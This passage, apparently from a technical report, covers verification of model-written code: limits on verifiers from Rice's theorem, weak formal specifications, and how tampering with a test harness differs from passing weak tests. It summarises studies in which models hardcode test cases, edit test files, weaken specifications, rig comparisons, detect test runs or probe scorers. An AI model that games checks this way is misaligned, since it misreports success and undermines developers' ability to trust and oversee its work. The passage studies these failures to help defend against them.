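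The result led Laidlaw and colleagues to recommend a penalty on χ² instead of the usual KL penalty. If training raises an accepted error from 0.1% to 10% of responses and scales down everything else in proportion, the KL divergence is only about 0.37, while χ² is about 9.8. In their language-model experiment, a large reward model stood in for the true reward and a smaller one was the proxy. The median true reward was 16.94 with the χ² penalty, 16.81 with the KL penalty and 9.16 with neither, compared with 16.37 for the base policy. The difference between the two penalties is smaller than the variation among the KL runs, so the evidence that χ² works better for language models is weak.

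For a model that acts over many steps, such as a coding agent, the bound requires comparing the situations the agent reaches as well as its choices in each one. In a simulation of diabetes treatment by Laidlaw and colleagues, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step led to blood glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in general, penalising only the change in individual choices can't guarantee an improvement. For a single response to a prompt, the two ways of measuring drift are the same.

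All of these transfer bounds require labeled responses from the reference policy, and the χ² bounds also require an estimate of drift, which a few extreme ratios can dominate. If the budget allows more labeling, a new audit of 300 accepted responses from the later policy is usually better, because its limit doesn't depend on how far the policy has moved.

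## Does undecidability rule out a complete code verifier?

Random tests always leave some chance of accepting a wrong program. A complete verifier would accept every correct program and reject every wrong one, so that R = c for every response. A simple argument shows that no finite test suite can do this when a task has infinitely many inputs, and a theorem from computability theory extends the result to every other kind of verifier.

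### A lookup table for every test suite

A program can pass any finite suite that compares outputs with expected answers by storing the tested inputs and their answers. If it returns a wrong answer for everything else, it fails on infinitely many inputs. Program B comes close to this, since it returns 0 for any untested list. The same method works for a suite of a million tests, though the lookup table may be too long for a model to write.

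This argument needs no computability theory, but it applies only to verifiers that evaluate a program by its outputs on a fixed list of inputs. A verifier that analyzes the code could detect the table and reject the program.

### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice proved a much broader limit in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. A property of programs is semantic if it depends only on what a program computes, not on how someone wrote it, and nontrivial if some programs have it and others don't. "Returns the median of every non-empty list" is both. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can always halt with the correct answer to whether a program has a given nontrivial semantic property.

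The proof relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing had shown that no algorithm can tell, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. Suppose someone had a procedure that decides whether a program computes medians. To find out whether a program `a` halts on an input `i`, we could write

```python
def t(xs):
    run(a, i)          # ignore the result
    return median(xs)
```

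`t` returns the right median for every list if `a` halts on `i`, and never returns anything if `a` runs forever. We could therefore determine whether `a` halts on `i` by applying the procedure to the code of `t`, without running `t`, so the procedure can't exist.

The theorem rules out a procedure that always halts and is right about every program. It still allows one that is right about every program a model is likely to write, or one that sometimes returns "don't know". RLVR can treat "don't know" as a rejection, so the theorem allows a useful verifier that never accepts a wrong program.

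### Testing can refute a program but not confirm it

Suppose a program halts on every input, and we can check any single answer. We can then list all possible inputs and test them one after another. If the program is wrong, we eventually reach an input on which it fails. If it is right, the testing never ends, because no finite number of passed tests proves that it is right on all the remaining inputs.

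The program has to halt for this to work, because a tester can't distinguish a very slow run from an endless one. But even for programs that always halt, no algorithm can decide correctness. A modified `t` could run `a` for only as many steps as the list has elements, then return the median plus 1 if `a` has halted and the median otherwise. This version always halts, and it is correct on every list exactly when `a` never halts on `i`. If `a` halts after a million steps, the fault appears only on lists of a million elements or more, and no general method can compute in advance how long a list the tester needs.

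A reference solution doesn't remove the difficulty, because Rice's theorem also applies to equivalence with a given program, which is a semantic property. Testing against the reference gathers evidence that the two programs are equivalent, which, according to Bergadano and Gunetti (1996), corresponds to the first notion of correctness that Budd and Angluin discussed in 1982.

### What a verifier can give up

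One way to avoid the theorem is to limit the inputs and the running time. A computer can test the median function on all 111,110 lists of one to five digits, but the result doesn't cover longer lists or larger numbers. Testing all 2^96 lists of three 32-bit integers would take about 2.5 trillion years at a billion tests per second.

Another way is to restrict the programming language. If programs can only add and compare integers, without loops or recursion, an algorithm can check them against specifications written in the same arithmetic. But nobody can write a median function for lists of any length in such a language. Requiring every program to halt isn't enough, as the second version of `t` shows.

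The third way is to accept only programs that come with a proof that they meet a formal specification, which usually states preconditions on the inputs and postconditions on the outputs. Finding a proof can be arbitrarily hard, but checking one is mechanical, because each step must follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule. In Lean, a proof assistant, a small program called the kernel checks every step. In Dafny, and in Verus, which verifies Rust code, the programmer supplies hints, such as facts that stay true on every pass through a loop, and an automatic solver completes the proof.

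Formal verification takes extra work and rejects some correct programs. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) reports that published verification projects often needed 3 to 10 lines of proof per line of code.

Any sound proof system must miss some correct programs, however long we search for proofs. If every correct program had a proof, we could search through all proofs and all tests side by side. For a program that always halts, we would eventually find either a proof that it is correct or a test that it fails. That would decide whether the program is correct, which no algorithm can do for all such programs.

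### How often models can supply a proof

Language models used to fail at most proofs about programs. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 189 programming tasks in Lean. With one attempt per task, OpenAI's o3 wrote correct code for 72.6% of them but a valid proof for only 4.9%. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) gave models formal specifications and asked for verified programs. The models succeeded on 27% of the tasks in Lean, 44% in Verus and 82% in Dafny.

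Newer systems do far better, partly because they can revise a proof after reading the checker's error messages. In *P³* (2026), an agent running Claude Opus 4.7 produced an accepted program and proof for 74.6% of the VERINA tasks. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) reports a proof of every theorem in a Rust benchmark, at a median of three minutes and about a dollar each. This result comes from a team that verifies code for customers and doesn't yet know how well the method works on specifications written from scratch.

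Some verification tasks depend on unsolved mathematical problems. The CLEVER benchmark (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) has 161 Lean problems adapted from HumanEval. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) found in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* that two of them depend on open conjectures, one about the Collatz sequence and one about prime Fibonacci numbers. A short program can pass ordinary tests for either task, but nobody can currently supply the proof.

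### A lower limit on correctness

Suppose the specification expresses exactly what the user wants, and the proof checker is sound, meaning that it accepts only valid proofs. Then every accepted program is correct:

R(x, y) ≤ c(x, y), and so J_R ≤ J_C

Valid proofs give a lower bound on the share of a model's programs that are correct, and valid tests give an upper bound, so a developer can use both. If 55% of the programs have a valid proof and 70% pass the tests, between 55% and 70% are correct.

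The proof checker is still a hackable reward in Skalse and colleagues' sense. Suppose training changes a policy like this:

| | Correct, with proof | Correct, without proof | Wrong | J_R | J_C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| After | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The reward rises from 0.2 to 0.6 while correctness falls from 0.9 to 0.6. Every rewarded program is still correct, so the hacked share stays at zero. Someone who uses only proved programs is better off after training, because they get one on 60% of attempts instead of 20%, but someone who uses every program is worse off, because only 60% of them are correct instead of 90%.

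The inequality also means that accuracy can't fall below the acceptance rate, so if J_R rises above 0.9 in this example, the model must be more accurate than it was at the start.

### When the specification is too weak

A proof checker compares a program with its specification, which may not match what the user wanted. Suppose the specification for the median task uses a common definition, which requires that at least half of the elements are no larger than the result and at least half are no smaller. Only one number satisfies this for a list of odd length, but for [1, 3, 5, 7], every number from 3 to 5 does. Program A, which returns 5, therefore meets the specification and can come with a valid proof. If the user wanted Python's `median`, this is an accepted error, and J_R can be higher than J_C.

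In *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026), an example specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this specification.

Expert-written specifications can have such gaps too. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of IronFleet, a distributed system that its developers verified in Dafny. The implementation ensured that each request ran only once, but the specification didn't require this. The study's researchers disabled the safeguard with a small patch, and the faulty program still passed verification.

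### Errors in published specifications

Thakur and colleagues designed the CLEVER benchmark to avoid specifications that trivial programs could satisfy. Sosso and colleagues ran three AI agents on it and found arguably wrong reference specifications in 80 of its 161 problems. Thakur and colleagues reviewed and accepted all of the findings.

In 48 of the 80, someone had mistranslated the requirement into Lean. The most common mistake was writing "and" instead of "implies". For the median, "if the list is non-empty, the result is its median" would become "the list is non-empty and the result is its median". No program can satisfy this for an empty list, so the specification rejects every correct program. Other specifications were too weak.

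The agent running Claude Opus 4.6 proved programs correct against 104 reference specifications, including 34 that had these flaws. About a third of the proofs therefore give less assurance than they appear to. That share doesn't measure how often the agent hacked a specification, because a program can meet a flawed specification and still do what the user wanted.

Silva and colleagues developed an automatic way to find loose specifications. They call a specification weak if it allows more than one output for some valid input. To prove that a specification is weak, their tool looks for a second program that also passes verification and an input on which the two programs differ. The averaging program and Program A would prove that the median specification above is weak, because they differ on the list [1, 3, 5, 7]. To prove that a specification is strong, the tool uses Dafny to verify that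 any two outputs allowed for the same input are equal.

In one task, the program had to compute the smallest number of rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too long. The specification required only that the answer not be negative. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original program returns 462, but a program that always returns 0 also passes verification.

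Silva and colleagues examined 3,910 verified methods from two datasets and found that 3,323 had weak specifications. The larger dataset includes weak specifications on purpose, so this is not an error rate. But among that dataset's single-method files, 70.2% of the specifications labelled strong were weak. In the smaller dataset, which people labelled, 19 of the 218 methods had a weak specification labelled strong.

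Whether a specification is weak in this sense doesn't depend on what the user wanted. A user who would accept any shortest route between two points needs a weak specification. A specification that allows only the high median is strong, but it is wrong for a user who wanted the average of the two middle values.

Models make similar mistakes when they write specifications themselves. In an example from *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), a task required pairs of numbers with no common factor above 1. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a specification that ruled out only pairs of even numbers, so it accepted 3 and 6.

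A proof checker can't judge whether a specification matches the user's request. Amster and colleagues divide this task between two models. One translates the formal specification into plain English without seeing the request, so it can't just repeat what the user asked for. The other compares the translation with the request. On a set of textbook Dafny programs, this method caught 94.5% of the 182 mismatched specifications, all of which had passed verification, and wrongly disputed about 8% of the faithful ones. It caught a smaller share, 88.4%, on mathematical statements in Lean. *Intent Formalization* (2026) argues that the user is ultimately the only authority on whether a specification is right.

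### Training against a proof checker

Tan trained a 7-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning on Dafny tasks. The average reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581. The reward gave partial credit to programs that compiled but didn't pass verification, so these figures aren't the share of programs that were verified.

Tan then read the model's outputs on five held-out problems and found that weak specifications explained some of the high rewards. One specification required only a non-negative result, and the model returned 0. Another contained a function that already computed the answer, so the model could write a correct program by calling it, without working out a solution. Five problems are too few to show how much of the overall gain came from such shortcuts.

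Tan next used Claude Opus 4.5 to rate the specifications in a broader set of 2,334 tasks and kept 1,149 that it judged reasonably faithful and not too easy. On these, the held-out reward peaked at 0.247 and ended at 0.097. The drop from the first run doesn't measure the effect of weak specifications alone, because the filter also removed easy tasks. A 30-billion-parameter model that could make up to four attempts, with Dafny's error messages after each failure, went from verifying 5.4% of held-out tasks to 31.1%. (The thesis's abstract gives a starting figure of 9.7%, which comes from the smaller model's run.)

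The problem is worse if the model can choose the specification. *Re:Form* (2025) rewarded a model for writing specifications that existing code satisfied, and the model learned to write weak ones. The paper added a reward for specifications at least as strong as a reference, which helps only if the reference is good.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, fixed the specification in advance. A model could otherwise raise its reward by weakening a postcondition, or by telling the verifier to assume what it was supposed to prove. Each submission received

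score = share of proof obligations met − 1 if the specification changed − 3 if the proof relied on a forbidden assumption + 2 if the program fully verified and neither penalty applied

An obligation is a single fact that the verifier must establish, such as that an array index stays within bounds. A legitimate partial proof scores between 0 and 1, and a legitimate complete proof scores at least 2. A submission that changes the specification scores at most 0, and one that relies on a forbidden assumption scores at most −2, even if it passes verification. Partial credit lets training distinguish a nearly finished proof from one that is far from finished, but it also lets a wrong program earn a positive reward. The average score is therefore no longer a lower bound on the share of correct programs, although the share of fully verified programs still is if the specifications are right.

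On held-out tasks from DafnyBench, a collection of human-written Dafny programs, the share of verified solutions rose from 66.1% to 93.5%, compared with 71.0% after training with a simple pass-or-fail reward. The specification check only tests whether the model has changed the specification, so a model could still return 0 when the specification asks for any non-negative number.

Ma and colleagues also used tasks based on real issues in Python projects. The model had to verify a separate, simplified program that captures the behaviour the fix requires. After training, it succeeded on 100% of held-out tasks, up from 56.3%. When the model also had to submit a patch for the project itself, the share of patches that passed the project's withheld tests rose from 59.6% to 72.5%. A proof about the simplified program doesn't cover the patch, so the developers still had to rely on tests for the code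 people would run.

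## Is tampering with the test harness a different failure from passing a weak test?

Even a complete verifier needs a harness to run it and record the result. We have mostly assumed that the recorded reward matches the test result. Program C violates this assumption by overwriting the record.

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, write the verdict as the output of an evaluator that runs a submission against test cases. We can use the same idea to define an intended verdict V, which is 1 if a program passes when the harness runs the tests and records the result as its developers meant it to. R is still the recorded reward and c is correctness, so

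R − c = (R − V) + (V − c)

The term V − c is the error of the tests, and R − V is the effect of tampering on the record. Each wrong program from the median task has only one of these errors:

| | Correct, c | Intended verdict, V | Recorded reward, R | R − V | V − c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct program | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Program A (wrong on even lengths) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Program B (lookup table) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
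| Program C (overwrites the result) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

All three are accepted errors, so Skalse and colleagues' definition treats them alike if the proxy is the recorded reward, but not if the proxy is V. Suppose a policy writes the correct program half the time and a rejected one otherwise, and training turns it into a policy that always writes Program C. The recorded reward rises from 0.5 to 1 while correctness falls from 0.5 to 0, so the recorded reward and correctness are a hackable pair. But V also falls from 0.5 to 0, so the tests ranked the two policies correctly and the failure is in the recorded reward.

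R − V detects tampering only when it changes the verdict. In one run by Gabor and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro edited the test script before its last test run, but its solution also passed the original script. They counted this as reward hacking, although R, V and c were all 1.

### One model for every kind of corrupt reward

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, deliberately put both failures into one model. They start from a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which actions move an agent between states and each state gives a reward. They then add a corruption function f, which can differ from state to state:

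observed reward in state s = f_s(true reward in state s)

In one of their examples, an agent in a boat-racing game circles in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly and losing every race. In another, an agent takes over its own reward channel. In both cases, f turns a low true reward into a high observed one. For Programs A, B and C, f likewise turns a true reward of 0 into an observed reward of 1, so the model does not distinguish tampering from passing a weak test.

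The model is still useful for showing what an agent can't learn from its rewards. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues measure regret, which is how much less true reward an agent earns than the best policy for its actual environment. They prove that if any true reward and any corruption are possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

To see why, suppose a robot can either stand in the shower or bake cakes. In one possible world only baking has true value, and in another only standing in the shower does, but the corruption makes the observed rewards the same in both. A robot that spends a fraction p of its time in the shower loses p of the possible true reward in the first world and 1 − p in the second, so it loses at least half in one of them. Moya and colleagues swap labels in much the same way in their argument about training records.

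To get positive results, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues assume that some states are known to be free of corruption and that only a limited number of the others are corrupt. They considered assuming instead that observed and true rewards are always close, but rejected this because a corrupt state can have full observed reward and no true reward. Every wrong answer that a checker accepts also has full observed reward and no true reward.

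### Tampering as a causal path

To separate the two failures, we need to know how an action affects the reward. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, draw this as a causal influence diagram, in which arrows show what can affect what. Their diagrams include three routes to a higher reward:

- action → state of the world → reward
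- action → implemented reward function → reward
- action → what the reward function observes → reward

The designer wants the agent to use only the first route. The second is reward-function tampering, which includes changing the function's output as well as its code. The third is input tampering, as when a self-driving car exploits a fault in its GPS receiver to appear to have arrived. The agent can gain reward by changing a variable only if the diagram has a path from an action through that variable to the reward, but a path alone doesn't show that the agent will gain.

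The reward function has a time index because it can change:

observed reward at time t = R(S_t; Θ_t)

intended reward at time t = R(S_t; Θ*)

S_t is the state at time t, Θ_t is the reward function in use at that time, and Θ* is the intended reward function. Programs A and B change only the state, by giving the harness a different program to test. Program C acts on the reward function's output. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues exclude ordinary gaming of a badly specified reward from their definition of tampering, so the definition doesn't cover A and B.

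In one example, an agent should push diamonds but not rocks into a goal area. Two tiles control whether diamonds and rocks earn +1 or −1, and the agent can change these rewards by stepping on the tiles. An agent that maximises observed reward sets both to +1 and pushes all the diamonds and rocks into the goal area. One remedy is an agent that evaluates every plan with its current reward function and ignores how a later change to that function would affect its future choices. Under certain assumptions, this agent gains nothing by switching the tiles.

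This remedy has no direct counterpart in GRPO, which reinforces whatever the harness records. Developers can instead isolate the harness so that the agent can't tamper with it. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues don't expect isolation to work indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may get around most defences. They also acknowledge that preventing tampering doesn't solve the problem of specifying a good reward. None of their remedies would make the three original tests reject Program A.

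### When a change outlasts the run

If the harness starts from a clean copy for every response, Program C always gets a 1, and R(x, y) is still a fixed function of the prompt and the response. The earlier results on hackability and inheritance then apply to tampering too.

They no longer apply if the change carries over into later runs. Suppose the harness runs a group of 16 responses in order and accepts two of the first eight. Program C runs ninth, and its change makes it and every later response pass. The harness then accepts 10 of the 16, so GRPO gives each accepted response an advantage of about +0.77 and each rejected one about −1.29. The same wrong program could therefore get −1.29 if it ran eighth and +0.77 if it ran tenth.

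Program C itself scores no better than the responses that run after it. In the next group every response passes, so GRPO gets no signal from the verdicts. J_R is then 1 for every policy, and we can't learn anything about the model from a jump in the acceptance rate. We could restore a fixed reward function by treating the harness as part of the state, but each response would then affect the rewards of later ones, which the single-response theory doesn't cover.

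### More tests or an isolated harness?

The two failures have different fixes. Adding valid tests reduces V − c, the gap due to weak tests, and isolating the harness reduces R − V, the gap due to tampering. Isolating the harness means keeping the same tests but preventing the program from changing them, the comparison or the record.

| | Original tests and harness | More valid tests | Isolated harness |
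|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | accepted | rejected | accepted |
| Program B | accepted | rejected | accepted |
| Program C | accepted | accepted | rejected |

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) similarly separates flawed rewards, which need a new scoring rule, from environments with too few constraints, which need bug fixes. It calls the boundary fuzzy because the reward and the environment define the task together.

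Isolation is hard for software tasks because, as *Truthgate* (2026) points out, benchmarks such as SWE-bench run their tests on the repository that the agent leaves behind, and the agent controls that repository.

Hu and colleagues built an ordinary evaluator and a strict one for the same tests. In the ordinary evaluator, the test framework loads files the model wrote, so a submission can interfere with how the run ends or how the framework compares values and reports failures. The strict evaluator calls the submitted function in a separate process and compares the returned values as text.

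A submission that passes the ordinary evaluator but fails the strict one has probably tampered, but the strict evaluator can also reject a program for unrelated reasons. Hu and colleagues therefore confirm a hack only if the code also contains one of three known kinds of tampering. This rule misses new kinds of tampering, as well as any tampering in a program that the strict evaluator also accepts.

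They first trained four open models on synthetic documents about the testing environment, then trained them with GRPO on 1,461 hard programming problems. They used the ordinary evaluator for the reward and the strict one only for auditing. In all four models, the ordinary pass rate rose above the strict one, and the known kinds of tampering accounted for most of the gap. The two Qwen models passed the strict evaluator on some problems, mainly by hardcoding the test cases. So the strict evaluator rejected programs like C and accepted programs like B, as expected from the table.

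Tampering also carries over between tasks more easily than most weak-test errors. Program B's table, for example, is useless on any other task. In the rough calculation for Li and colleagues' experiment, training pushes a shared error up in proportion to u − J_R, where u is the share of prompts on which the error passes. If every task uses the same harness, u is 1 for Program C, so training never pushes its tampering down.

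Hu and colleagues saw this kind of transfer between models. They gave other models ten accepted submissions that a tampering model had written for different tasks, as examples. Claude Opus 4.7 then wrote confirmed hacks in 84.9% of its submissions, and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%.

### Borderline cases

Some programs don't alter the harness but behave differently when it runs them. The Astropy patch in Rajan's audit took effect only inside two named tests. This is a weak-test error, because the harness ran the tests as intended. A new test with a different name could catch the patch, but catching a program that recognised every test run would require a test run that looks like ordinary use.

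In the same audit, the patch that recognised the tests' random seeds works like Program B, but with seeds instead of lists. It leaves the harness intact, so isolation wouldn't help, but running the tests with new seeds would expose it.

Reading hidden tests is harder to classify because it leaves the harness unmodified. Gabor and colleagues' agents could write a solution that opened the test file at runtime and copied the answers. Adding more tests to that file wouldn't catch such a solution, but tests in a file it couldn't open would. If the developers intended only for the harness to run unmodified, V is 1 and this is a weak-test error. If they also intended to keep the answers from the program, V is 0 and the pass came from a breach of the intended process.

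So V, like c, depends on a choice. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues note that their definition of tampering also depends on choices, namely what conditions the designer intended and which part of the environment counts as the reward function. Some efforts to learn about a scorer are serious however we classify them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents had attacked the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, apparently mainly to learn how its scorer worked.

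A program can also return a value whose own code makes the comparison with the expected answer succeed. The program doesn't edit any tests or records, but its code does part of the checking that the harness is supposed to do. Hu and colleagues count this as tampering. It also counts as tampering under the practical test, because adding more tests wouldn't catch it but a comparison made outside the program would.

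| Program's behaviour | Alters the process or record? | Caught by more valid tests? | Caught by isolation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises particular tests | No | Yes | Only if it hides which test is running |
| Recognises any test run | No | No | Only if the run looks like ordinary use |
| Recognises fixed seeds | No | Yes, with new seeds | No |
| Reads the test file while running | No | Only if it can't read the new tests | Yes, if the file is out of reach |
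| Controls its own comparison | Yes, without editing the harness | No | Yes, if the comparison happens outside the program |

### How studies count the two failures

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) made tasks whose tests contradict the description. They used 103 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, and 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. In the "one-off" version, a language model changed the expected result of one test. In the "conflicting" version, it kept the original test and added another with a different expected result. The researchers told the models being tested to follow the description, and to stop and explain if a test contradicted it.

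Every correct program fails these tests, so any program that passes must be incorrect, and nobody has to judge the code. For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers also checked that the original fix failed the altered tests.

The pass rate counts both failures together. A program can pass a one-off test without touching the harness by returning the wrong answer that the test expects for that input. The conflicting version is harder to pass this way because the same call must produce two different results. To pass it, a model has to edit the tests, override the comparison, keep track of earlier calls or detect which test is running.

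GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench problems. Claude Opus 4 classified the passes on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks and found that Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of theirs, while GPT-5 and o3 used a wider mix of methods. On the one-off tasks, OpenAI's models mostly wrote special cases for the tests. Two models with the same pass rate can therefore need different fixes.

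Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini also varied access to the tests. Making the tests read-only and undoing any changes before scoring worked well against Claude Opus 4.1, which mainly edited tests, but didn't stop models from writing special cases or rigging comparisons. Hiding the tests reduced passes to nearly zero but also lowered performance on the original tasks.

The rates also depend heavily on the instructions. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench problems, GPT-5 passed 1% under the strictest prompt and 92% under a looser one. The loosest prompt asked for a program that both followed the description and passed all the tests, which was impossible. But GPT-5 also passed more than 85% under a prompt that asked only for the described function and prohibited changes to the tests. When models could stop and flag a faulty SWE-bench task for a person, GPT-5's rate on the conflicting version fell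 from 54% to 9%. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) adds that impossible tasks don't show whether a model would exploit shortcuts when an honest solution is available.

Gabor and colleagues counted the two failures separately on tasks that mostly had honest solutions. The exceptions were nine problems whose tests rejected some valid answers or broke the problem's own rules:

| | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (2.5 Pro) |
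|---|---|---|---|
| Hardcoded tests, 145 sound problems | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Changed the tests or test script, 145 sound problems | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Heuristic solution, 145 sound problems | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
| Hardcoded tests, 9 flawed problems | 44.4% | 33.3% | 22.2% |

The only test-file change they counted as a hack was Gemini's harmless edit, described earlier. (Gemini also deleted the test script several times after solving the problem, apparently to tidy up.) Hardcoding was far more common on the flawed problems. There were only nine flawed problems, so the percentages are rough, but they suggest that tests that reject correct programs can push a model toward writing programs like B.

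These figures count reward-hacking behaviour, whether or not the tests accepted the result. At least two of Claude Code's three hardcoded solutions on the sound problems failed even the visible tests, so R was 0. Heuristic solutions, such as one that returns 0 for every large input, don't count as reward hacking in this study, but a wrong one that passes is still an accepted error.

Other studies divide these failures differently. Deshpande and colleagues have separate categories for exploiting a test suite and manipulating the execution environment, but they put editing tests in the first category, along with gaming test coverage. About 39% of their sessions contain more than one type of hack, most commonly editing tests combined with targeting particular test cases. A developer therefore can't use their category totals to work out how much isolation would help.

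### Can training on one failure lead to the other?

In 2024, Denison and colleagues trained models on a series of environments that started with simple forms of gaming, then tested them in one where they could tamper with their own reward. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), the models tampered in under 1% of cases. Neither retraining them not to game the simpler environments nor training them to be harmless eliminated the behaviour. The review cautions that the sequence of environments was artificial and may not arise in ordinary training.

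Hu and colleagues cite a 2025 study of coding environments by MacDiarmid and colleagues as showing that reinforcement learning can draw out reward hacks from what a model already knows about test software. *Truthgate* cites the study's finding that hacks learned in real production environments can generalise to broader misbehaviour.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b on coding tasks with exploitable rewards. Its hack rate on the LiveCodeBench part of *ImpossibleBench* rose from 3% to 38%. Versions they had also trained to follow written rules, including one against gaming evaluations, still learned to hack. The 38% includes both writing special cases for the tests and tampering, so it doesn't show which of the two the model learned.
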